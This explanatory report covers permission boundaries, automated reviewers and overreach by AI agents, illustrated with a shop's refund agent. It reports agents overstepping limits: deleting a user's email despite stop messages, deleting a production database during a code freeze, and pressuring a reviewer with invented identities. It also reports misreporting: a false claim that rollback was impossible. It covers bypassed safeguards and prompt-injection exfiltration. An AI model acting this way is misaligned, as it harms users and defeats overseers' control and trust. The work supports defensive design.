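Yang and colleagues, whose work on short scope sentences came up earlier, repeated the 128 tasks in November 2026 with newer versions of three products. The reviewer in Claude Code missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in Codex missed 78 of 84, and the one in Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, missed 28 of 35. These counts include only actions that reached a reviewer. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones, so there is little evidence that they could tell them apart. The Claude Code reviewer's answers also varied when the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more. It missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

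Switching to a stronger model left the number of missed actions about the same in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell to one in 24 because the stronger model refused to answer whenever a request reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

As described earlier, most of these actions broke rules that nobody had stated. The vaguest requests used "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the answer key still marked other people's jobs as off limits. A reviewer that read the request literally had no reason to object. Claude Code's reviewer is instructed to distrust targets the agent chose for itself, but the agent had also chosen the authorized jobs, so following that instruction strictly would have blocked actions on those too.

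Yang and colleagues then varied what the reviewer knew. These are the combined results for ten model setups:

| What the reviewer received | Out-of-scope actions missed |
|---|---|
| The request and the agent's tool calls | 58% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 62% |
| The request with a sentence stating its scope, and the tool calls | 9% |
| The same, plus tool outputs | 2% |

Tool outputs can reveal who owns a job, but this helps only if the reviewer has also been told that ownership matters. When it has, seeing the outputs cuts its miss rate from 60% to 4% on cancellation commands that contain only a job number. Withholding tool outputs, as Anthropic does, therefore protects against planted instructions but reduces accuracy somewhat.

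*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) also found that clearer rules help. Beno, who develops a commercial approval tool, tested 23 models with one-sentence rules and with the same rules plus examples of what each did and didn't cover. The examples helped every model catch more hazards. With them, the model Beno examined most closely caught 98.2% of hazards, up from 89.3%, and needlessly interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions, down from 30.6%. The tool calls were synthetic, written and labeled by other models, so results on real work could differ.

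Clear permission is not enough when the reviewer cannot see what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a system called Caper that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool that looked safe destroyed a file, each paired with a harmless task that used the same command. The report reduced the share of harmless tasks the reviewer blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%. With the report, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's auto mode, although the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer instead of Anthropic's.

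Caper depends on a sandbox, because a trial run is safe only if the system can undo it. The system can restore a deleted file but can't take back an email or a payment, so the shop could use this method for scripts that tidy its records but not for refunds.

Anthropic has also given its reviewer more information. The reviewer now checks whether a destination is public before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic reports that after changes of this kind, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in adversarial tests with the safety firm Apollo Research.

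### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex has the narrower job of considering only actions that would leave the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In OpenAI's snapshot, it denied seven of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so interruptions fell from 720 to three.

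The Codex reviewer denied 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Codex had the highest miss rate of the three products in the November retest, so here too the result depends heavily on whether the danger is obvious. Yang and colleagues also found that Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had identified as unauthorized. When the scope was stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows this, since the reviewer can approve an action if either the risk is low or the user has clearly authorized it.

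OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits stay the same, but a model instead of a person decides whether to allow exceptions. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them. It also warns that the reviewer offers no guarantee and can't detect harm inside the sandbox.

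Cursor likewise uses lists of allowed commands and a sandbox to settle most actions. A small model then reviews the rest and can open files to check what a script does. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. They don't give a miss rate. During development they ran the same cases repeatedly, and when the model's answers varied, they usually found that the policy was unclear.

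In a test that Anthropic commissioned, no planted instruction succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its reviewer and sandbox on. Nearly all the attacks also failed against the Anthropic models without auto mode, so the test is little help in judging what their reviewer adds. With neither reviewer nor sandbox, 19.03% succeeded against Codex, so the two together stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

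### How much of the boundary a reviewer can replace

Both Anthropic and OpenAI already had sandboxes when they added automated reviewers. OpenAI found that some users, frustrated by the drawbacks of enforcement described earlier, had switched the sandbox off or written rules that made it nearly useless. So a boundary strict enough to work without judgment was often too strict for the agent to do its job, which counts against the claim that fixed limits alone let people stop watching agents.

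A good reviewer does make the boundary's task much easier. In the earlier example, the boundary alone had to block 90% of harmful actions to replace the shop's clerk. If a reviewer checks everything the boundary lets through, the requirement becomes

(1 − b)(1 − d) ≤ 0.1.

With d at 83%, as in Anthropic's test, the boundary has to block only 41% of harmful actions. With d at 30%, as for the actions that reached the reviewer in AmPermBench, it has to block 86%, only slightly less than 90%. The shop's d probably differs from both, because harmful actions that pass a boundary tend to look ordinary. A reviewer could stop a refund to a customer who never complained, but if a customer falsely reports a cracked kettle, everything the reviewer reads supports the refund.

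Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In a separate test on 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues required two models to agree before a request could proceed. This prevented the first model's only wrongful approval but blocked another 171 of the 767 legitimate requests.

Most companies that use auto mode also keep firm limits in place. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and Gusto restricts what its agents can access before the reviewer considers any action. Anthropic now tells its own reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even when the user asks. These limits make sense because the reviewer can give different answers about the same action and can mistake a loosely related remark for consent. A fixed rule, such as a payment service rejecting a second refund on the same order, avoids both problems.

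The best results so far came from stating the limits to both the agents and the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues added the scope sentence and ran the tasks again, the share that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Little of this improvement came from the reviewers, because the agents had read the same sentence and kept to it.

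## Whether agents keep to limits they are only told about

Summer Yue directs research at Meta on the alignment and safety of superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, she asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting her email anyway. Over the next three minutes she sent it four messages from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running deletion commands. She had to run to the computer it was working on to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

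In a post that Willison quotes, Yue says the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more text, and her instruction was lost. The model can only act on the text it receives, so it may not have deliberately disobeyed her. Her explanation doesn't account for why the stop messages, which arrived after the deletions had started, had no effect.

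If the mail program had required Yue's approval for each deletion, losing the instruction would have mattered much less. Many organizations set limits the way she did, by writing them into the request. Such a limit works only if the model still has the instruction, interprets it correctly and follows it.

### AuthorizationBench: limits implied by the request

The test of overreach by Zhang and colleagues mentioned at the start is called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded what its principal had authorized, drawing on online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a contract like those described earlier. A run counts as complete if it meets at least one of the contract's criteria for finishing the task, and as overreach if the agent takes any action the contract lists as unauthorized. For example,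 the shop might ask its agent why a customer's refund is late. If the agent finds and reports the bank's delay, it has completed the task. If it also pays the refund a second time, the run counts as both complete and overreach.

Language models built most of the tasks from these contracts, and other models checked each stage. The researchers then created 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. Two people reviewed 35 of the tasks. One judged all 35 well designed, and the other judged 33 well designed.

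The researchers confirmed that an agent could finish each task without overreaching, and that it could also carry out the unauthorized action. They deliberately left that action possible because, if the software had blocked it, a run without violations might have shown only that the block worked, not that the agent kept to the limit.

AuthorizationBench also omits any text that names the unauthorized action or warns against it, so the agent has to work out the limit from the request. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents infer limits, and provides little evidence about whether they obey explicit prohibitions.

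Zhang and colleagues ran every task on four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. Overreach occurred in 1,315 runs (19.2%). A model judged whether each run included overreach, and a person who checked 100 runs agreed with its judgment in 97.

| Model | Overreach, low reasoning effort | Overreach, high reasoning effort | Tasks completed |
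|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% | 92.2% |

More reasoning made no difference overall, but it reduced overreach by 3.1 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and increased it by 3.4 in Claude Sonnet 5. Both changes were statistically significant. Overreach also varied by harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol overreaching in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third. A company can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, or even to the same model in a different product.

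Agents overreached in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its limits. In one unfinished run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a sales target in its own workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and was still searching when it ran out of steps.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That is true of tasks like theirs, which all contained a pressure that had led an agent astray before or was modeled on one that had. Ordinary tasks often contain no such pressure. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the actions listed in the contract, so it misses any overreach the researchers didn't anticipate. Its tasks were also limited to five minutes, too short to reproduce what happened to Yue after a long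 session.

The 19.2% also can't be used as r, the harmful share of actions in the earlier formula. It is a share of tasks, not actions, and more than a third of the overreaching runs came from tasks in which the unauthorized action did no direct harm.

Overreach seems to recur on particular tasks instead of occurring at random. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration, which made 720 combinations of task and configuration. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, about 47% of the combinations would have included it at least once in three runs, but only 24.3% did. The shop could therefore find many of the situations in which its agent overreaches by testing it on a varied set of past complaints.

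### Ordinary pressure and planted text

Much research on agent security concerns attackers who plant instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared planted text with ordinary pressure, using 87 pairs of tasks with the same setting and similar stakes. One task in each pair contained malicious text, such as a direct command or a forged approval. The other contained something that might come up on any working day, such as an outdated instruction, an urgent item next to the one the user had asked about, or an approved procedure with more steps than an available shortcut.

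All four models overreached more often under ordinary pressure than when they were given malicious text, with overall rates of 23.5% and 17.6% of runs. At the shop, an agent checking one complaint might see an angrier one below it and refund both. A program that scans messages for planted instructions would not flag either complaint, because both customers are genuine.

The comparison shows that an agent that resists attacks well may still exceed its authority often. Attackers aren't necessarily the smaller problem, though, because the difference depends on how persuasive the researchers made each kind of pressure, and developers have trained recent models specifically to resist planted instructions. Each planted text was also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can adapt and try again, which earlier tests showed to be much more effective.

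Higher stakes did not clearly make the agents more careful. In 91 pairs that differed only in whether the unauthorized action would cause direct harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss, agents overreached in 17.9% of runs where it would cause harm and 20.8% of runs where it would not. That difference could be due to chance, so an organization shouldn't count on an agent being more careful when overreaching would cause harm.

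### Agents that ask first

The agents could also message a simulated user, who replied only when contacted, refused anything outside the contract, and never volunteered the limits. In 31.8% of runs, agents consulted the user before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%).

Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs with such a consultation and 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreach were about 40% lower when the agent had asked. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked more often when the limit was easy to notice. To find out whether asking prevents overreach, researchers would have to make agents ask in some runs and not in others.

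The timing of the questions also complicates the comparison. Agents asked the user a question in 313 of the overreaching runs, but in 214 of these they asked only after the first unauthorized action, too late to prevent it. Yue's agent would have counted as consulting her if it had deleted the mail and then asked whether she was happy with the result. Agents that reliably asked beforehand might therefore do better than 14.0%.

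Asking would probably be less effective with real users, because the simulated user refused every unauthorized proposal, while the rule-writers in Yan's study approved most of the overreach they were asked about. An instruction to "ask if unsure" also leaves the model to decide when it is unsure. If the harness pauses the agent before every deletion, the user is asked first even if the model has no doubts.

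### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs

An agent can stay within its task and still use far more power than the task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in 544 scenarios. In each, the agent had three ordinary tools and three with broader powers, and any one of the six could do the whole job. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. The agent can use the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

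The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, but a second call would have worked. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The lowest rates were below 10%, but even the careful models became less careful as errors accumulated. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after one failure in 13 scenarios, and after two failures in 35. Failed calls are common in real work, and each one gives the agent a reason to try a more powerful tool. If the shop's refund service is down for ten minutes, an agent that also has access to the payment database might edit a customer's balance there.

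Training models to refuse harmful requests did not stop them from choosing over-privileged tools. In two small models, this training greatly reduced harmful behavior, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Each tool did what the user had asked, so there was no harmful request to refuse. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing the rate in another small model from 64.9% to 27.0%.

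It is much easier to give an agent an instruction than to retrain it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models with different kinds of guidance. In one version, the agent received an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work, to avoid the others unless absolutely necessary, and to retry failed tools first. In another, each tool's description ended with a label that rated its power from 1 to 10. A third version had both. These are the shares of scenarios in which the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point:

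| Model | No guidance | Instruction | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 76.5% | 57.0% |

All of these uses were avoidable, because any ordinary tool would have worked on a second try. The instruction and labels together lowered the rate in all five models, but three still used an unnecessarily powerful tool in at least 39% of scenarios. The original measure excludes much of this use, because it leaves out anything that happens after the agent has tried all three ordinary tools. By that measure, Kimi K2.5's rate with both kinds of guidance was only 1.7%.

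Labels alone mostly changed the order in which agents tried tools. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B without guidance switched to a powerful tool after a single error. With labels, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool and succeeded.

Caution can also make an agent less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%, perhaps by recommending a retry. Even irrelevant text can change what an agent does. When the researchers replaced the power ratings with typical response times, DeepSeek-v3.2 used powerful tools in 84.0% of scenarios, up from 62.9%, partly because it gave up on fewer tasks.

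The instruction in these tests was a general principle with an exception for necessity, and the model decided what was necessary. In the earlier experiment with maintenance tasks, one sentence stating the exact scope was enough to stop out-of-scope proposals. Concrete limits probably work better than principles, but these two experiments can't establish that because they used different models and tasks. "Change only the files I created" leaves a model much less to decide than "use no more access than necessary".

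### Agents with access to the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents can act outside a test when nobody states a limit. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, using seven models, of a test in which agents tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. In ten runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations, for a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

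In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm, but notes that in several cases the only protection was a watchful person.

Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the model's 43 runs (21%) as affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overreached in one of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44 runs. The overall rate of 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often any one model overreached.

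AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the conditions differed from those in which the public uses the models. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders or use the internet for other purposes, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude that the test had no solution within its intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the test properly.

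It is unclear whether the agents knew their targets were real. In a September 2026 assessment of separate incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one run to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and the shop shouldn't expect its refund agent to invent fake identities. But access given to an ordinary agent for one purpose can also allow many others, as the internet access did in AISI's case.

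No agent escaped the sandbox that separated the test from AISI's other systems, but AISI says none tried to, so the incident doesn't show how well the sandbox would have contained them. AISI responded by restricting internet access more finely and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It didn't test whether an explicit instruction would have prevented the behavior.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of unintended actions by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-reading tool. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude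 workarounds* (2026) reports that one of the submissions was an invented tip to the police. Anthropic reports that these actions had minimal real-world effect and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

The link-shortening cases show why an agent's attitude to limits still matters when software enforces them. A tool that checks only the address in a request may let through a shortened link to a forbidden page. A person who respected the purpose of the restriction would stop and ask rather than use such a link just to finish the job. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations, so it did not leave those tests to the model's discretion.

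### Telling an agent and stopping it

An instruction and an enforced limit affect different parts of the earlier formula. A clear instruction lowers r, because the agent attempts fewer harmful actions, while enforcement raises b, the share of attempts that software blocks. If an instruction prevents a share k of the harmful actions an agent would otherwise attempt, the number that get through without a reviewer is

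N r (1 − k)(1 − b).

In the shop's example, the boundary alone had to block 90% of harmful actions to replace the clerk. With an instruction as well, the requirement is

(1 − k)(1 − b) ≤ 0.1.

The tool-choice results give a rough idea of how much k can vary. The instruction and labels together reduced GPT-5.2's use of powerful tools by 85% and Qwen3.5-397B's by 49%. If harmful refunds fell by the same proportions, the boundary would have to block only 33% of the remaining attempts with the first model but 80% with the second. The effect on harmful refunds may be quite different, and both models are older than those in AuthorizationBench. Still, the example shows how the same instructions could protect a shop far less after it switches to a cheaper model.

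The payment service would enforce the same $100 limit with either model, even if the harness had dropped the instruction during a long session or several errors had made the agent more likely to take shortcuts. Only an enforced limit holds regardless of the model's judgment, provided that it covers every route and has no flaw the agent can exploit. Parkinson and colleagues' proposed elastic least privilege scheme therefore treats the model that plans the agent's actions as potentially hostile.

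Telling the agent about an enforced limit is still worthwhile. If the payment service rejects a $150 refund without explanation, the agent may split it into smaller payments because it sees the rejection as a technical obstacle. If the agent knows that $100 is the most it may pay on any order, it is more likely to send the case to the manager.

Some limits, such as refunding only fair complaints, can only be given to the agent as instructions. The shop can make these as concrete as possible, for example by telling the agent to ask for a photograph of any item reported as broken, and can test the agent on past complaints before using it. Beyond that, the shop relies on the model to send a $64 refund to the right customer.

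## Harm done with permissions the agent was granted

Permission checks can't distinguish a wrong $64 refund from a right one, which leads to a serious objection that permission boundaries move risk instead of removing it. An agent blocked from doing harm in one way may do it in another way that the boundary allows, and an organization that no longer watches each step will be slower to notice.

Whether the objection holds depends on how the harm came about. Sometimes the agent had access that its job never required, and a tighter boundary would have prevented the damage with little downside. In other cases the agent needed the permission it used to do the damage, and any limit on that permission would also have blocked useful work.

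### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an app. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), this wiped out data for more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

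The agent disobeyed Lemkin, but it used only access it had. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of course slides, lists the missing safeguards. The freeze existed only as written instructions, which the model could ignore. One credential opened both the development database, where programmers try things out, and the production database, which held the live records. Nobody saw the exact change before it ran, and the agent's own account was the only record of what it had done. In that account, the agent said a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature covering database changes.

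Separate credentials for the two databases would have stopped the deletion however the agent interpreted the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by NDTV, and said the company had started to separate the databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that changes now go to the development database, and that developers must move them into production by hand. This adds a step that developers did not need when the agent worked directly on the live app.

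Even with separate databases, a destructive change written by the agent can reach the live records, but only when the developer publishes it. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing an update that changes the database can cause downtime or data loss without careful planning. The developer can try the change on the development database first, and a person is more likely to be paying attention at the publishing step.

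Masad also pointed out that Replit keeps backups that a user can restore with one click. Backups make a deletion less harmful, but only if the agent can't delete them too. Fortune (2026) describes an agent at another company that ran into a credential error, then deleted the production database and all backups of customer data in nine seconds. A person watching the agent could hardly have reacted in time. Putting the backups behind a separate credential would have prevented almost none of the agent's useful work, since few tasks involve deleting backups.

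### ServiceNow's salary test

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run internal services such as IT support and human resources. In 2025, its own security team got an agent built for routine HR requests to change employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) relays an account that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, gave to Analytics India Magazine. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database. It wasn't supposed to use that function, but the only safeguard was the model's own judgment, which the testers bypassed with prompt injection.

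Removing the function would have made the attack fail without affecting the agent's useful work. An agent that answers questions about leave needs to read leave balances, but it does not need to change anyone's pay. Restricting functions takes time, because one tool often bundles several of them and an administrator has to find out what each does and allow only the necessary ones.

Someone also has to recheck what an agent can do as its tools change. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's reach can grow without any change to its code, because an administrator adds a tool or a tool's provider changes what the tool does. Anthropic warns that a tool running on another company's servers can change at any time after a customer has approved it.

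In both the ServiceNow test and the Replit case, the permissions were broader than the job required. They are therefore poor evidence that boundaries merely move risk instead of reducing it, and better evidence that organizations grant too much access, as the surveys of cloud accounts and GitHub workflows found.

The objection is stronger if the agent's job is to enter pay raises. The agent then needs write access to the pay database, and someone who talks it into entering a false raise is exploiting that access. The company could allow only raises that match a form signed by a manager, but then the agent couldn't correct an obvious typing error without going back to the manager. Casey favors having a person approve high-stakes changes before they happen, so the agent might draft each raise and queue it for that approval. This would keep the boundary safe, but the agent would lose some of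 the autonomy the boundary was meant to provide.

### An approved address with several uses

Anthropic's Cowork could send data only to addresses on an approved list, which included Anthropic's own because the product has to contact the model. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The network filter let the files through because their destination was on the list. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

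The company had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. It now considers each entry permission to do anything a program can do at that address. When it approved its own address so that Cowork could reach the model, it also approved uploads to any customer's account. The shop would make the same mistake if it approved an email provider so that the agent could apologize to customers, because the provider will deliver to any mailbox.

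Taking the address off the list would have stopped the theft, but it would also have stopped the product from working. Anthropic instead added a filter inside the virtual machine that allows a request only if it carries the credential issued for that session, so an upload using an attacker's credential fails. This probably inconveniences users very little. It means more work for engineers, because an organization would need a similar filter for every service whose uses it wants to restrict. Each new filter can also have flaws, as Anthropic's original one did.

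This kind of harm is also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic notes that when planted text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

### Harmless permissions that are harmful together

Two permissions that are each safe alone can cause harm together. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem with statistical databases, in which someone learns a protected fact from several queries that each look safe. Suppose a company lets an HR agent report the total pay of any group of five or more people, to keep individual salaries private. A user asks for the total of a ten-person team, which is $700,000, and then for the total of nine of its members, which is $620,000. Both queries obey the rule, but subtracting one total from the other shows that the tenth person earns $80,000.

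Agents make this problem worse because people use them to combine information. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can read a calendar, location data, email and contacts, and may infer a relationship that no single source reveals. A simpler combination is reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. The attack on GitHub users described earlier was similar because the agent could both read private code and publish text.

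Little existing technology limits what an agent can work out from everything it has read. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanisms and found that eight did nothing to limit this, while two, which track how information flows or record where it came from, helped partly. None of the work they reviewed limits the cumulative use of information to what the original task needs, although they caution that such a mechanism may exist outside their sample. Parkinson and colleagues' proposal to ban certain combinations is narrower, because it covers only those someone has thought of in advance.

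Because the shop's agent can both read orders and send emails, the most obvious risk is that it could send one customer's address to another. The shop can block this by setting the mail server to let the agent email only the address on the order it is working on. But then the agent couldn't ask the courier about a lost parcel or reply to someone who received the order as a gift. The shop could add the courier to the permitted addresses, but it would then have to consider which customer details the agent might send there.

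A broader rule would forbid the agent from sending anything after it has read text from an outsider. Every complaint is text from an outsider, so the agent could not do its job under this rule. The strictest systems in the earlier tests completed so few tasks for much the same reason.

### Authority passed to other agents

Some organizations use a coordinating agent that gives parts of a job to other agents, called sub-agents. Surapani and colleagues trace how this can go wrong:

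1. A user asks the coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the messages contains planted text requesting a payment.
3. The coordinating agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the user authorized only reading.
4. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service pays.

The payment service can identify the finance agent, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. This is the confused deputy problem across two programs, and each program's permissions may look reasonable for its own job.

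The website Simplicity Digital (2025) describes a similar weakness in a commercial product, ServiceNow's Now Assist, whose default settings allowed agents to discover one another and form teams. A user with few permissions could plant text where a more powerful agent would read it, and that agent might then steal data or alter records. Turning off automatic discovery would close this route, but an administrator would then have to decide which agents may work together, and agents could no longer find help for unplanned tasks.

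A more general remedy is that authority may only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. If A(P) is again the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows, this requires

A(P_sub) ⊆ A(P_coordinator).

A credential called a macaroon can enforce this. Its holder can add restrictions, such as a single order number or an expiry in ten minutes, but can't remove any. A coordinating agent that is only allowed to read invoices can't create a macaroon for payments. This protects the invoices' owner only if the finance agent has no payment credential of its own and the payment service can check the restrictions.

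The rule also stops an agent from delegating tasks it isn't permitted to do itself, which are one of the main reasons to delegate. Suppose the shop's complaints agent tries to delegate a $120 refund for a smashed lamp to an accounts agent. The complaints agent can't pass on authority to pay more than $100, so the accounts agent can't make the refund on its behalf, and a manager has to do it.

Sub-agents can also improve security. Anthropic suggests having one read untrusted material and return only structured facts. At the shop, a sub-agent could read each complaint and report just the order number and the type of damage, which leaves little room for a planted instruction. But the report would also omit a customer's remark that a replacement would be better than a refund. Anthropic warns that the arrangement can backfire if the coordinating agent trusts a report more because its own sub-agent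 wrote it.

### 400 wrong refunds in one night

None of these limits would stop the shop's agent from refunding a kettle that works, but the shop can still reduce the harm such a mistake causes.

Suppose the agent misreads a new returns policy and issues 400 wrong refunds of $100 in one night. The shop loses $40,000, even though every refund is within the $100 cap. If the payment service also caps total refunds at $2,000 a night, it stops after the twentieth refund, limiting the loss to $2,000 without having to check which refunds are wrong.

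More generally, let a be the most the agent can pay at once, q the number of payments it can make per hour, t the number of hours before someone stops it, and T the limit on the total over that time. The loss is then at most

min(a q t, T).

The agent in the example made 50 refunds an hour, each for $100, for eight hours, a total of $40,000. A cap on each refund limits its size but not how many refunds the agent makes an hour or how long it continues. If the shop had limited the agent to five refunds an hour, it would have lost at most $4,000 over those eight hours.

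A nightly limit helps much less if nobody notices the problem for weeks. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report about a customer-service agent that started approving refunds outside company policy. One customer who received such a refund left a positive review, and the agent kept approving refunds to get more good reviews for weeks before anyone caught it. At the shop, three weeks of wrong refunds up to the nightly limit would cost 21 × $2,000, or $42,000, slightly more than the one bad night without a limit.

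The nightly limit therefore gives the shop time to find the mistake. The shop can stop watching each refund, which is the benefit claimed for boundaries, but somebody still has to check refunds from time to time. An alert when the agent reaches the limit would help with sudden failures, but it would miss an agent that wrongly pays out $1,900 every night.

The limit also delays legitimate refunds. If a courier drops a pallet and 60 customers receive cracked $64 kettles, the shop owes them $3,840. The payment service refunds 31 of them before it reaches the limit, and the other 29 must wait for the manager. Wrong refunds count toward the same limit, so on the night of the misread policy, honest customers would have to wait too. An attacker could also use up the limit on purpose. The shop could avoid these delays by setting the limit high enough to cover the most it would legitimately refund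 in one night, but it could then lose that much to wrong refunds on any night.

Similar limits apply to other kinds of harm, and each has its own cost:

| What the shop limits | Example | Harm that remains | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $2,000 in refunds a night | Up to $2,000 a night until someone notices | Honest refunds wait after a bad delivery |
| Rate | Five refunds an hour | Up to $4,000 in an eight-hour night | Customers wait at busy times |
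| Irreversible actions | The money leaves the shop's account after 24 hours | Wrong refunds that nobody checks in that time | Every customer waits a day |
| Combinations | One refund per order | Wrong refunds on separate orders | A customer can't get a second refund if another item breaks |

The UT Austin slides recommend choosing controls based on how serious an action's consequences are and whether it can be undone. An agent may read files and make local edits without asking. It notifies a person of changes that others can see but that can be undone. Emails and other consequential actions outside the organization need a person's approval of the exact action, and the approval lapses if any detail changes. Permanently deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

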